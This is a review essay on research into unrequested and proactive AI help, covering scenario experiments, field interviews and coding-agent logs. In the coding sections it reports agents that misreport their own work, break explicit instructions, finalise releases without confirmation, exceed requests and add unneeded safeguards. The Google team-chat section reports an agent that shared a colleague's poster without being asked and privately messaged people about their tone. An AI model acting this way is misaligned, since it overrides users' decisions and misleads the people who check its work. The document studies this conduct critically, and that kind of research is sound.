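Harari and Amir use self-affirmation theory to explain why people can react badly to help they didn't ask for. The theory holds that people want to see themselves as capable and become defensive when something challenges that view. An unexpected offer of help can be such a challenge, called self-threat, because it can imply that the helper thinks the person is struggling. The person may respond by refusing the help or thinking less of the helper. Someone who asks for help has already decided that they could use some, so receiving it implies less about their ability.

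The idea comes from research on human helpers. Maryland Smith Research (2021), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, describes four studies of unrequested help at work. Two used simulated workplace scenarios, one had workers reflect on their own experiences, and one followed consultants at a multinational firm. In all four, employees were more likely to feel threatened when the help came from a higher-status coworker, and they viewed the helper more negatively as a result. An AI has no rank, but it may well be more skilled than the person it helps, which could have a similar effect.

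### Two studies with working adults

Harari and Amir tested this with full-time workers in the United States. In the first study, 761 people imagined they were on a consulting team preparing a client presentation. Some imagined asking for help with ideas, and others imagined getting a message offering it. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor.

In the second study, 571 people imagined the same job with "PPointAI", an AI built into PowerPoint. In the scenario, they asked it for help, or it offered to work on some ideas and asked whether to proceed, or it said it "took the liberty" of helping and attached a draft presentation.

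Participants rated their self-threat with five statements, such as "This helper makes me question my competence". They also rated how willing they would be to accept the help and how useful they expected the helper to be.

| Imagined situation | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Expected usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked Taylor | 1.83 | 6.24 | 5.79 |
| Taylor offered | 2.83 | 5.46 | 5.44 |
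| Asked ChatGPT | 2.37 | 5.43 | 5.31 |
| ChatGPT offered | 2.70 | 4.91 | 5.08 |
| Asked PPointAI | 2.47 | 5.38 | 5.52 |
| PPointAI offered | 2.93 | 4.88 | 5.27 |
| PPointAI did it at once | 2.84 | 5.08 | 5.38 |

Self-threat was higher when ChatGPT offered help than when people asked for it (p = 0.015), but the effect is small. Who took the initiative accounts for under 1% of the variation in self-threat that the other factors leave unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.008). If the ratings followed a bell curve, then about 57% of the time a random person who got the offer would report more self-threat than a random person who had asked (50% would mean no effect). Average self-threat was also low. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, as the ratings suggest, a typical participant disagreed that the helper made them doubt themselves, even when it offered help unasked.

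The effect was three times as large with Taylor, the human colleague, as with ChatGPT. Unrequested help was about equally threatening from either, but requested help was much less threatening from Taylor. Harari and Amir think this is because people are used to asking each other for favours and returning them, but don't have that relationship with an AI. The paper's summary that AI help was more threatening than human help therefore applies only to requested help.

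### Asking first did not help

Self-threat was no lower when PPointAI offered help and waited than when it made the draft without asking. The groups were large enough to rule out a large benefit from offering first. If they were equal in size, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.27 points, so offering could be at most about 0.18 points less threatening than acting. That is only half the amount by which self-threat was higher for acting than for reactive help.

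This complicates Horvitz's rule that the AI should ask whenever it is unsure. Asking may still prevent mistakes, but if the offer itself makes people feel judged, a confirmation button won't change that.

The result is weaker evidence about intrusion, because the person could ignore PPointAI's draft as easily as they could decline its offer. PPointAI acted on a claimed task when it drafted a presentation the person was already working on, but it didn't replace their work or send anything to the client. A stronger test would compare an AI that overwrites the person's slides with one that asks permission first.

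### How much does self-threat explain?

Harari and Amir also asked whether self-threat is the reason why people are less willing to accept unasked help. They used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of an experimental change into a part that goes through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't. The indirect part is a product:

indirect effect = a × b

Harari and Amir report that the indirect effects through self-threat were statistically significant but don't give their sizes, so they have to be estimated from the published figures. In the first study, unasked help from ChatGPT raised self-threat by 0.33 points, and willingness fell by 0.42 for each extra point of self-threat. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.14. Willingness fell by 0.52 in all, so self-threat would account for roughly a quarter of the fall. This is only approximate, because the 0.42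 figure comes from people with either helper, not just ChatGPT.

In the second study b was −0.47. By the same calculation, self-threat accounts for a little over 40% of the fall in willingness when PPointAI offered help and nearly 60% when it acted at once, though the total fall was smaller when it acted. People rated their likelihood of using the technology in future at 58.7 if they had asked for help and 55.6 if PPointAI had just made the draft, a difference within the margin of error.

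Even these shares may be too high. Although the researchers randomly assigned who imagined asking for help, they couldn't do the same for who felt threatened. Someone who dislikes AI might agree that it makes them doubt themselves and also say they would refuse its help, without the first causing the second. The ratings of Taylor also give reason for doubt, because people found Taylor's unasked offer at least as threatening as ChatGPT's but were more willing to accept it. They were about as willing to accept Taylor's offer as they were to accept help they had requested from ChatGPT.

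A simpler explanation could account for some of the fall in willingness. People who imagined asking for help had, in the story, already decided that they wanted it. In the other versions, there was no indication that people needed help, so they might have turned down an offer just because they were doing fine.

Harari and Amir suggest that an assistant could praise what someone has done well before proposing changes, or describe its contribution as ideas to build on their draft. They haven't tested either approach. An experiment on praise would also test whether self-threat makes people resist unasked help. If it does, reassuring them about their competence should make them more willing to accept the help.

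### An AI that offers to take over the code

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Göttingen have run a series of similar experiments. The one that most closely resembles losing a task to an AI is in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024). Its 92 participants imagined writing code for a new feature and noticing that it was taking longer than usual. In one version, they asked an AI called CoCreator to take over. In the other, CoCreator remarked without being asked that they were taking longer than usual, and offered to take over. In both versions, the AI would write the code and share it with the team as final, without the person reviewing it.

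The person is described as slow in both versions of the scenario, which addresses the objection that only those who asked for help needed it. People still had to type "YES" before CoCreator took the job, so it never took a task without consent.

Participants rated how much less capable the AI made them feel (their loss of competence-based self-esteem) on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.45 when they asked for help and 4.21 when CoCreator offered it. This difference was not quite statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, gender and how often participants write code. Satisfaction with the system differed more clearly, averaging 4.23 when participants asked for help and 3.14 when CoCreator offered it.

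Lost self-esteem explains little of the reaction, though. Unasked help lowered people's intention to use CoCreator by 1.64 points, and by 1.41 points after the researchers accounted for the loss of self-esteem, so about 86% of the drop had some other source. People may have disliked being watched while they worked, or thought it rude of CoCreator to mention how slow they were. Testing a version of CoCreator that offered to take over without mentioning their speed would help separate these explanations.

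The unrequested offer of help lowered self-esteem more among people who knew more about AI. The estimates imply a loss of about 1.8 points for someone one standard deviation above average in AI knowledge and roughly none for someone one standard deviation below. The sample was only 92 people, so this pattern needs to be replicated before anyone bases a design on it.

What the task means to the person also seems to matter. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 135 people in which unasked help raised self-threat more when the task was part of how people see themselves. Self-threat in turn made them less willing to accept the help. For example, a novelist might welcome an AI's unasked fixes to a spreadsheet but resent its fixes to their dialogue. If the same is true when an AI takes over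 tasks a person has claimed, the target game may understate how much people mind, since probably few of its players saw catching targets as part of who they are.

### A skilled helper can be worse

*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports the experiment most relevant to the claim that people dislike intrusion whatever the partner's skill. The experiment varied who initiated the help and how competent the AI was compared with the person, for tasks central to a software developer's identity. Among 199 developers, unasked help raised self-threat only when the AI was more competent than they were.

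So skill matters here, but in the opposite direction from what a designer might hope. Under inequity aversion and the control premium, by contrast, people should put up with an intrusive partner once it earns them enough. If a partner's skill is itself threatening, improving it increases both what people gain from the partner and what they dislike about it.

The finding that other AIs caused no threat is less certain. If the researchers divided the developers evenly among six combinations of initiative and competence, each group had about 33 people. With ratings as varied as Harari and Amir's, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be nearly 0.7 points, twice the effect they found for ChatGPT. The study could easily have missed a small threat from an equally skilled AI.

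A later experiment asked a wider set of questions and found a similar pattern. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people four videos of an office meeting in which a team lead had an AI called TAI, a Bluetooth speaker in a decorated earthen pot, on the table. TAI was either skilled, with precise and relevant suggestions, or unskilled, with vague and partly wrong ones. It either waited to be addressed or spoke up frequently. Half of the participants answered as the team lead and half as a team member. The table gives average ratings by those who answered as the lead.

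| TAI in the meeting | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | Autonomy (1 to 5) | TAI seems like a superior (1 to 7) | TAI seems like a teammate (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, waits | 4.55 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 4.28 |
| Unskilled, speaks up | 3.87 | 3.73 | 2.12 | 3.20 |
| Skilled, waits | 5.79 | 3.71 | 2.28 | 5.44 |
| Skilled, speaks up | 4.21 | 2.44 | 5.20 | 2.96 |

The team leads felt most confident, and thought of TAI most as a teammate, when it was skilled and waited. When the skilled TAI spoke up, their confidence fell, their sense of autonomy dropped sharply, and it began to seem like their boss. When the unskilled TAI spoke up, their confidence fell less than half as much and their sense of autonomy barely changed. Across both groups, speaking up made the job seem less meaningful and less satisfying only when TAI was skilled.

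Together these studies suggest that people object to unasked help for at least two reasons. An unskilled helper wastes their time (participants called the unskilled TAI "useless" and "clumsy"), while a skilled one leaves them with less to contribute. People may therefore dislike unasked help at every level of skill, as Mayer and colleagues conclude about intrusion, but the helper's skill could still affect how they feel.

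A skilled AI made participants who answered as the meeting's lead feel more positive about the situation, but it made those who answered as team members feel less positive. One team member thought that the lead "doesn't seem to have many ideas or solutions himself". A person whose AI keeps solving their problems in front of colleagues may have good reason to mind, regardless of how it affects their self-image.

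Two features of the videos make the comparison harder to interpret. The proactive TAI talked a lot, and participants complained of constant interruptions, so they may have objected more to how much it talked than to its talking without being asked. Participants also noticed the difference in proactivity much more when TAI was skilled (t = 7.7, versus 3.0 when unskilled). Speaking up may have done more damage in the skilled version partly because participants perceived more of it.

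All this complicates experiments that gradually improve an intrusive partner's play to see when people accept it, because better play would also make the partner more threatening. Researchers could avoid this in the target game by paying the person a bonus for each target the bot catches. Raising the bonus would make the intrusive bot more valuable without making it look more skilled.

### What people can tell us about imagined help

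The experiments by Harari and Amir, Diebel and colleagues, and Ghosh and colleagues all rely on imagined situations, as does the one on identity-relevant tasks. When people use a working assistant, proactive help tends to differ from reactive help in timing, quality and amount, and it is hard to tell which of these they are reacting to. The advantage of a written scenario is that researchers can keep nearly everything else the same and cheaply test the hundreds of people needed to detect a small effect.

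But participants in these studies hadn't done any work, so they had nothing to lose and had shown no ability that the help could call into question. The feeling could be much stronger for someone who has spent a week on a presentation. It could also be weaker in practice, because being asked whether the helper makes you question your competence may prompt that doubt, and a busy person might dismiss the pop-up and forget it.

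A scenario also captures only a first reaction. The same message might seem less threatening, or more annoying, the fiftieth time. Participants never find out whether the help was any good, so they can't change their minds based on how useful it was. Harari and Amir acknowledge that they measured intentions rather than behaviour, and that a longer history with an assistant might change how people respond.

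In the research on human helpers, the field study of consultants found the same pattern as the simulated scenarios, which is somewhat reassuring. For AI, the University of Göttingen's *DFG-Projekt Harmful Help from Information Systems* says that the Darmstadt and Göttingen researchers plan large field experiments with two companies. They intend to measure self-threat, as well as performance and acceptance over a longer period.

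### Unasked help with word puzzles

Unasked help can improve people's results on a real task. In *Humans Over-rely On Help From Artificial Intelligence In Problem-Solving* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2025), participants took the Remote Associates Test, in which they look for a word that connects several others. For example, "cheese" connects "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". After answering each question, they either could request help from an AI or got it without asking, and then they answered again.

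People who got help without asking for it changed more of their answers and ended up with more correct ones. They were also more likely to discount a first answer that had been right, which the researchers call over-reliance.

Both can be true at once. Suppose people get 40 of 100 questions right on their own. With help on request, they correct ten wrong answers and change two right ones to wrong, for a total of 48. With unasked help, they correct 24 and change six to wrong, for a total of 58. The unasked help causes three times as many new errors, but the total is still ten answers higher. Whether that is better depends on the task. In a quiz, only the total matters, but a doctor who drops a correct diagnosis because of an AI may do more harm than a few extra correct diagnoses can make up for.

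People who get help automatically probably see more of it than people who must ask, who may not bother or may not realise that they are wrong. This difference could explain the improvement even if the AI's timing did not, and it would fit Mayer's doubts about waiting for people to ask.

This result and the scenario studies have opposite implications for designers. Unasked help can make people less willing to use an assistant but more successful when they do use it. However, the help in the word test wasn't fully intrusive, because people had already given their own answer and always made the final decision.

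### Letting people decide in advance when the AI steps in

Another live experiment tried a compromise, in which the AI acts without being asked but follows a rule the person has set. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved *Rush Hour* puzzles, sliding cars around a crowded grid to let a red one out. A third had no AI. Another third could press a button to have the AI make a chosen number of moves. The rest set a timer before each puzzle, choosing how long they could pause before the AI took over and how many moves it would make, such as five moves after ten seconds. Any action reset the timer, and players could stop the AI at any point.

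Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent every second and by another five cents for each AI move. Participants earned a bonus equal to the average amount they had left. The AI always followed the shortest solution from the current position.

Progress on the puzzles was about the same in all three groups (p = 0.93). People without AI had more money left than people with the timer (p = 0.049), so on average the help wasn't worth what it cost. In puzzles where the AI played, the button and timer groups used similar amounts of help (24 and 21 moves, respectively).

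People with the timer rated the AI higher for helpfulness (5.0 against 4.1 out of 7) and for the quality and sufficiency of its help (4.8 against 3.8). Neither difference was significant before adjustment. Both became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people used help or how far they got, but not when they adjusted for the money left. Only four of the 15 adjusted comparisons were significant, all narrowly, so the evidence for the timer is encouraging but far from conclusive.

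People showed no sign of resenting an AI that moved their pieces without a new request. One wrote that it "felt like a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely". In the button group, two people wished that the AI would step in by itself when they were stuck. People with the timer had in effect agreed to the help in advance by choosing the delay and the number of moves, so the help may not have surprised them or implied that they weren't coping. The experiment had no group in which the AI chose when to help, so it can't show how much that agreement mattered.

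Other research that Luo and colleagues describe also suggests that timing can make unrequested help welcome. Kuang and colleagues had an AI make suggestions to people looking for usability problems in software. The participants did the analysis about equally well whether the suggestions came before, during or after a problem, but they preferred to get them immediately after it.

A pause can mean that someone is stuck, but it can also mean that they are planning their next move. Luo and colleagues asked people in the group without AI what kind of help they would have liked. Ten of the 12 who systematically planned their moves wanted help only on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error preferred help prompted by their failed attempts. An AI that treated a pause as a sign of trouble would start moving the cars while a planner was still working out what to do.

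## AI agents at work: field studies, usage records and surveys

People at work rarely mark their claims as clearly as a player who clicks on a target. A developer may ask how some code works, intending to decide later whether to change it, and a colleague may keep a half-finished poster in a shared folder until it is ready to show. Researchers therefore can't simply count how often an AI takes a claimed task. They look at what people hand over, take back or complain about, or ask people which tasks they would rather keep, though each method misses some intrusions.

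### Making advertisements with an agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with either an AI agent or another person. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in an online workspace with a chat window. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It could do almost everything a person could, including writing and editing text, choosing or generating pictures and sending messages, but only a person could submit an ad. Every ten seconds it could act or wait, so it had many chances to rewrite a headline the person was still working on.

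On average, the AI wrote 58% of the text. Ju and Aral compare this with 50% in the human pairs and conclude that people delegated more to the AI. But the human figure had to be 50%, because two partners' shares always average one half. More seriously for studying intrusion, the measure counts everything the AI wrote as delegated, even if the person didn't ask for it. This would include a headline the AI wrote to replace the person's own uninvited.

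Other data suggest that people handed over much of the writing on purpose. Those with an AI partner made 73% fewer edits of their own and sent 56% more messages, and a larger share of their messages were about the task. They mostly told the AI what to write instead of writing it themselves. The AI's share of the text also rose by 6.6 percentage points around when someone praised its work, while praise for a human partner had no significant effect. People may have delegated more once they had seen what the AI could do.

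The totals imply that each person made about 5.8 ads when paired with an AI and 3.8 when paired with another person, a gain of 50%. But a human pair made about 7.6 ads together, more than one person with an AI. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each ad, which must have taken time. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether the AI raised people's output or only slowed them down less than a human partner did.

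A separate group of people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. Text from teams with an AI scored 0.32 points higher, but their pictures scored 0.14 points lower. Their texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them nearly five million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well. Among people with an AI partner, those who left more of the writing to it got better ratings for the text but submitted fewer ads.

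This kind of experiment can measure how a team performs when its AI is free to intrude. The software recorded every keystroke, so the data should show when the agent changed text that someone was still writing. Ju and Aral didn't count such cases, and they describe no survey question about whether people liked their partner. The participants were online workers paid $9 for a single session, and only the ad campaign took place outside an experimental setting.

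### An agent in the team chat

Intrusions are easier to recognise when people describe them. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at Google whose teams had added an AI agent to their group chats, documents and bug trackers. More than 20 teams used the agent over five months. It responded when someone called on it, but also filed bugs, scheduled meetings and created documents on its own initiative.

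One participant had a poster in the team's folder and told colleagues in the chat that they couldn't wait to show it. The agent promptly posted the link, although the participant had kept the decision about when to share it for themselves. Other participants described the agent offering to arrange a meeting when colleagues were happily debating in the chat, or turning a brainstorm into documents nobody wanted. One morning, developers arrived to find a mass of comments from the agent about supposed errors in a document, and lost time dealing with them.

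The agent could also appear to claim work it wasn't doing. One person found that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was handling it and stayed quiet, so the person got no useful help from anyone.

Several people felt watched, and some were shocked when the agent sent private messages about their tone. Some moved conversations into chats without the agent, either to discuss sensitive matters such as hiring or to keep a space of their own. One person thought their team might be using the shared chat less than before. If so, an agent designed to help teams share information made this team share less. But this is only one person's impression, and message counts from before and after the agent arrived would be better evidence.

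Many of the complaints were about poor work. The agent treated old notes as current and took jokes literally. People were pleased when it did well, for example when it found a design document that a tech lead had overlooked for a month. One participant said it found a bug by a route no human would have tried, but also complained that it "polluted" documents.

How the agent was introduced seems to have mattered too. People who saw it as their own team's experiment tolerated its mistakes. One person who felt that it had been "thrust upon us" said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." That person might have accepted more initiative from an agent that had first proved itself. Others compared it to a new colleague who starts with easy tasks. At least some of them would let a partner do more without asking once they had seen that it was competent, which counts against the idea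 that people dislike intrusion however skilled the partner is.

Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews can't show how common these reactions are. Some of the paper's authors also built the agent, although a separate group did the interviews and the analysis. Interviews can reveal claims that nobody had stated, such as the one on the poster, but usage records mostly can't.

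### When people take over from a web agent

People also step in on work they have given to an AI, which is roughly the reverse of an AI intruding on a person's task, and these interventions leave a clear record. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each do 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override at any point. Ten of the tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, were the same for everyone, and each person chose the other ten.

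People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in the tasks they chose. These averages may be too low, because the paper elsewhere gives a total of 1,476 human steps, or nearly four per task. People stepped in for three main reasons:

- The agent had made a mistake or was stuck in a loop.
- It was doing something the person didn't want, often because the instructions had left out a preference, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy.
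- The website was too complicated for it, or the person wanted to prevent a mistake that would be hard to undo.

The list doesn't include participants wanting to do the task themselves. But they had agreed to give these tasks to an agent, and they probably didn't choose ones they wanted to keep.

Guo and colleagues sorted the 20 participants into four types: those who almost never stepped in, those who stepped in late and then finished the job themselves, those who kept taking turns with the agent, and those who made a quick correction and handed the task back. These types are best treated as descriptions of this sample, because it is small and the method always produces the number of groups the researchers ask for. Still, the differences show that a request for permission at every step would suit some people much better than others.

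If an agent could predict when a person would intervene, it could ask at that point and otherwise carry on. This is close to Horvitz's rule with a learned estimate of what the person wants. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict interventions and tested them on 251 steps, about 37 of which were interventions. The table gives each predictor's accuracy and its F1 score for interventions, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of predicted interventions that happened and R is the share of actual interventions that it predicted.

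| Predictor | Steps predicted correctly | F1 for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts no intervention | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always predicts an intervention | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 0.286 |
| Best trained model | 85.3% | 0.302 |

The best trained model had the same accuracy as a rule that always predicts no intervention. It is more useful than that rule because it catches some interventions, but its F1 score is only slightly higher than that of a rule that predicts one at every step. The paper's reported improvement of 61.4% to 63.4% is the increase in accuracy, in percentage points, over the same models before training, when they were right less than a quarter of the time.

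Guo and colleagues then built an agent that asks for input only when it predicts that the user will intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 had rated the earlier agent. Only four people had used both, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The new agent presumably also asked less often, which people might have liked even if its timing had been no better than chance.

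### Coding agents that do more than developers ask

The largest usage records come from software development, where agents edit files and run commands on their own. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine. The table shows what went wrong, with some episodes counted in more than one row. The last column is the number of episodes divided by the number of sessions.

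| Problem | Share of episodes | Episodes per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% | 30 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 21 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 18 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 14 |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 9 |
| Went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.2% | 8 |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | 2 |

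Going beyond the request comes closest to intrusion. In one common pattern, a developer asks a question and the agent treats it as permission to change the code, making a decision the developer hadn't yet made. In another, the agent makes a small job large by adding things nobody requested. This extra work is unwelcome, but often nobody had claimed it.

In some cases, breaking an instruction was also an intrusion. Some developers had explicitly reserved the final decision by telling agents to mark a task as done only after the developer approved it, and the agents ignored this. Other developers had told the agent not to ask for confirmation, and it asked anyway, so the first row also includes cases where the agent was more hesitant than the person wanted.

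In about 90% of the episodes, developers lost only time and trust. Tang and colleagues found 11 with damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit boundary, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation. Among episodes where the log shows how the problem ended, developers took over the work themselves in 13% of those where the agent had gone beyond the request. This was a higher rate than for any other problem, perhaps because undoing the extra work is easier than explaining to the agent how to undo it.

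Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, and a smaller share of their objections was about agents going beyond the request. The share about broken instructions rose. Agents may not have broken more instructions, since objections became less frequent overall, but the rising share suggests that they improved faster at programming than at keeping to limits. Intrusion may therefore not disappear as AI gets more capable.

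The logs contain only objections that people typed, so they miss developers who quietly undid the agent's changes, or who resented them and let them stand. Experiments with no developer present avoid this gap. One such experiment, *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026), tests whether agents can remove logging code, the lines that record what a program is doing. Even the agent that was best at leaving unrelated code alone scored only 59.9% on this. In 54% of its tasks, it also missed something that the real project's developers had removed.

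Agents may also add safeguards that a job doesn't need. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) identified 44 recurring situations of this kind from 18,922 coding sessions. Its automatic screening flagged 6,078 passages, but one model's mark was enough to flag a passage, so this number can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

### How often developers interrupt and discard work

For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. (Tang and colleagues' data include 5,785 sessions from the same source, so the two studies overlap.) Developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work afterwards in 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

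Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the changes developers saved to their projects. Developers chose to leave out about 30%, and the agents themselves had rewritten most of the other code that wasn't saved. A developer may object because the code doesn't run, or discard it because it was a failed attempt, so neither the rate of objections nor the share of code saved measures intrusion.

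Agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code in 41% of sessions, none of it in 25%, and shared the writing with the developer in the remaining 34%. The shared sessions took a median of 5.5 minutes and $0.92 of computing for every 100 lines saved, compared with 10.7 minutes and $2.71 when the agent wrote nearly everything. Security flaws were also about three times as common per line when the agent wrote nearly everything.

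This seems to support the idea that teams do better when people keep part of the work, but the comparison is biased towards shared sessions. Every line a developer writes adds to the total without adding to the agent's bill, and the recorded time leaves out any coding done before or after the session. Developers also chose how to work, and the jobs they left entirely to the agent may have differed from the ones they shared. A fair test would randomly assign developers to keep or give up part of the same job.

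### What people say they would delegate

Usage records cover only people who already use an agent, and only the tasks they give it. Surveys can also cover people who don't use agents and tasks that users don't delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States with experience of AI. Each rated nine tasks from a set of 45, one from each of nine areas of life and work. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

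Across all the ratings, 16% were for "none", 18% for "a little", 26% for "a moderate amount", 26% for "a lot" and 15% for "the entire amount". On a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), the averages were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of ratings were for "none". Workplace tasks averaged 1.96, and 11% of those ratings were for having the AI do everything.

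People who wanted the AI to do at least some of a task also described how it should work. Of the descriptions the researchers could classify, two-thirds asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to do the work itself. About a quarter asked for both. One person wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. They may be right, but only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override what the AI did.

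Wheeler and colleagues also summarise *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), an earlier Stanford University survey by Shao and colleagues that covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought was technically necessary. They may have valued doing those tasks themselves, trusted AI less than the experts did, or known about difficulties the experts had overlooked.

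### Keeping a task because it is enjoyable or because AI is unreliable

Survey data on which tasks people want to keep don't show whether they distrust the AI or enjoy the work. Someone who does their own accounts because they expect an AI to make mistakes should be willing to hand them over once it stops making them, but someone who writes stories because they enjoy it will probably want to carry on however good the AI becomes. Only the second person would dislike an intrusion regardless of the AI's skill.

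Wheeler and colleagues come fairly close to separating them, because they asked people both how much they trusted an AI to complete the task and how worried they would be that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling. Their statistical model estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant:

A = 0.473T − 0.077F + other factors

The survey used five-point scales to measure how much of a task people wanted AI to do, how much they trusted AI, and how much they worried about losing fulfilment. Going from no trust to complete trust was associated with an increase of about 1.9 points in how much people wanted AI to do, while going from no worry to extreme worry was associated with a decrease of only about 0.3. Both effects were statistically significant. In this survey, people's doubts about AI mattered much more than their fear of losing something worthwhile. One would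 expect the opposite if people kept tasks mainly because they enjoyed them.

These numbers probably exaggerate the contrast. Someone who likes the idea of an AI doing a task may report both trusting it and wanting it to do more, even if the trust doesn't cause the wish. The question about fulfilment also measures only strong attachment to a task, since a person can enjoy cooking without fearing that their life would be duller if an AI found the recipes. And 62% of the sample reported a positive attitude to AI.

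As a more direct test, the questionnaire let people who wanted the AI to do little or none of a task choose from a list of reasons, including that a mistake would be too serious and that they enjoyed doing the task themselves. Wheeler and colleagues don't report how often people chose each reason. As in the scenario experiments on unasked help, people were imagining an AI and hadn't lost any work to one.

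### Where stated wishes and behaviour disagree

People say they want to stay involved, which seems at odds with coding sessions in which the agent writes nearly everything. Part of the difference is in who was studied, since developers who install a tool to publish their AI sessions are probably keener on agents than most people. Even developers who left nearly all the writing to the agent still decided what was acceptable. In Baumann and colleagues' data, they objected to the agent's work about as often when it wrote nearly everything as when they shared the writing.

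The equal partnership that workers most often asked for in the Stanford survey is harder to find in the coding records, where only about a third of sessions mixed human and AI code at all. The survey covered many occupations and the records cover one, so programmers may want something different from other workers. Sharing a task may also sound better in a questionnaire than it feels in practice, when someone has to keep track of what the other partner has changed.

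People may also overestimate how often they want an agent to ask for approval. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have shifted from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Some of this increase may have occurred because people who disliked working this way had probably stopped using Claude Code long before their 750th session.

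Even an accurate record of delegation doesn't show whether people were glad to delegate. A developer who wanted to write the code but delegated it to meet a deadline leaves much the same log as one who was happy to avoid writing it.
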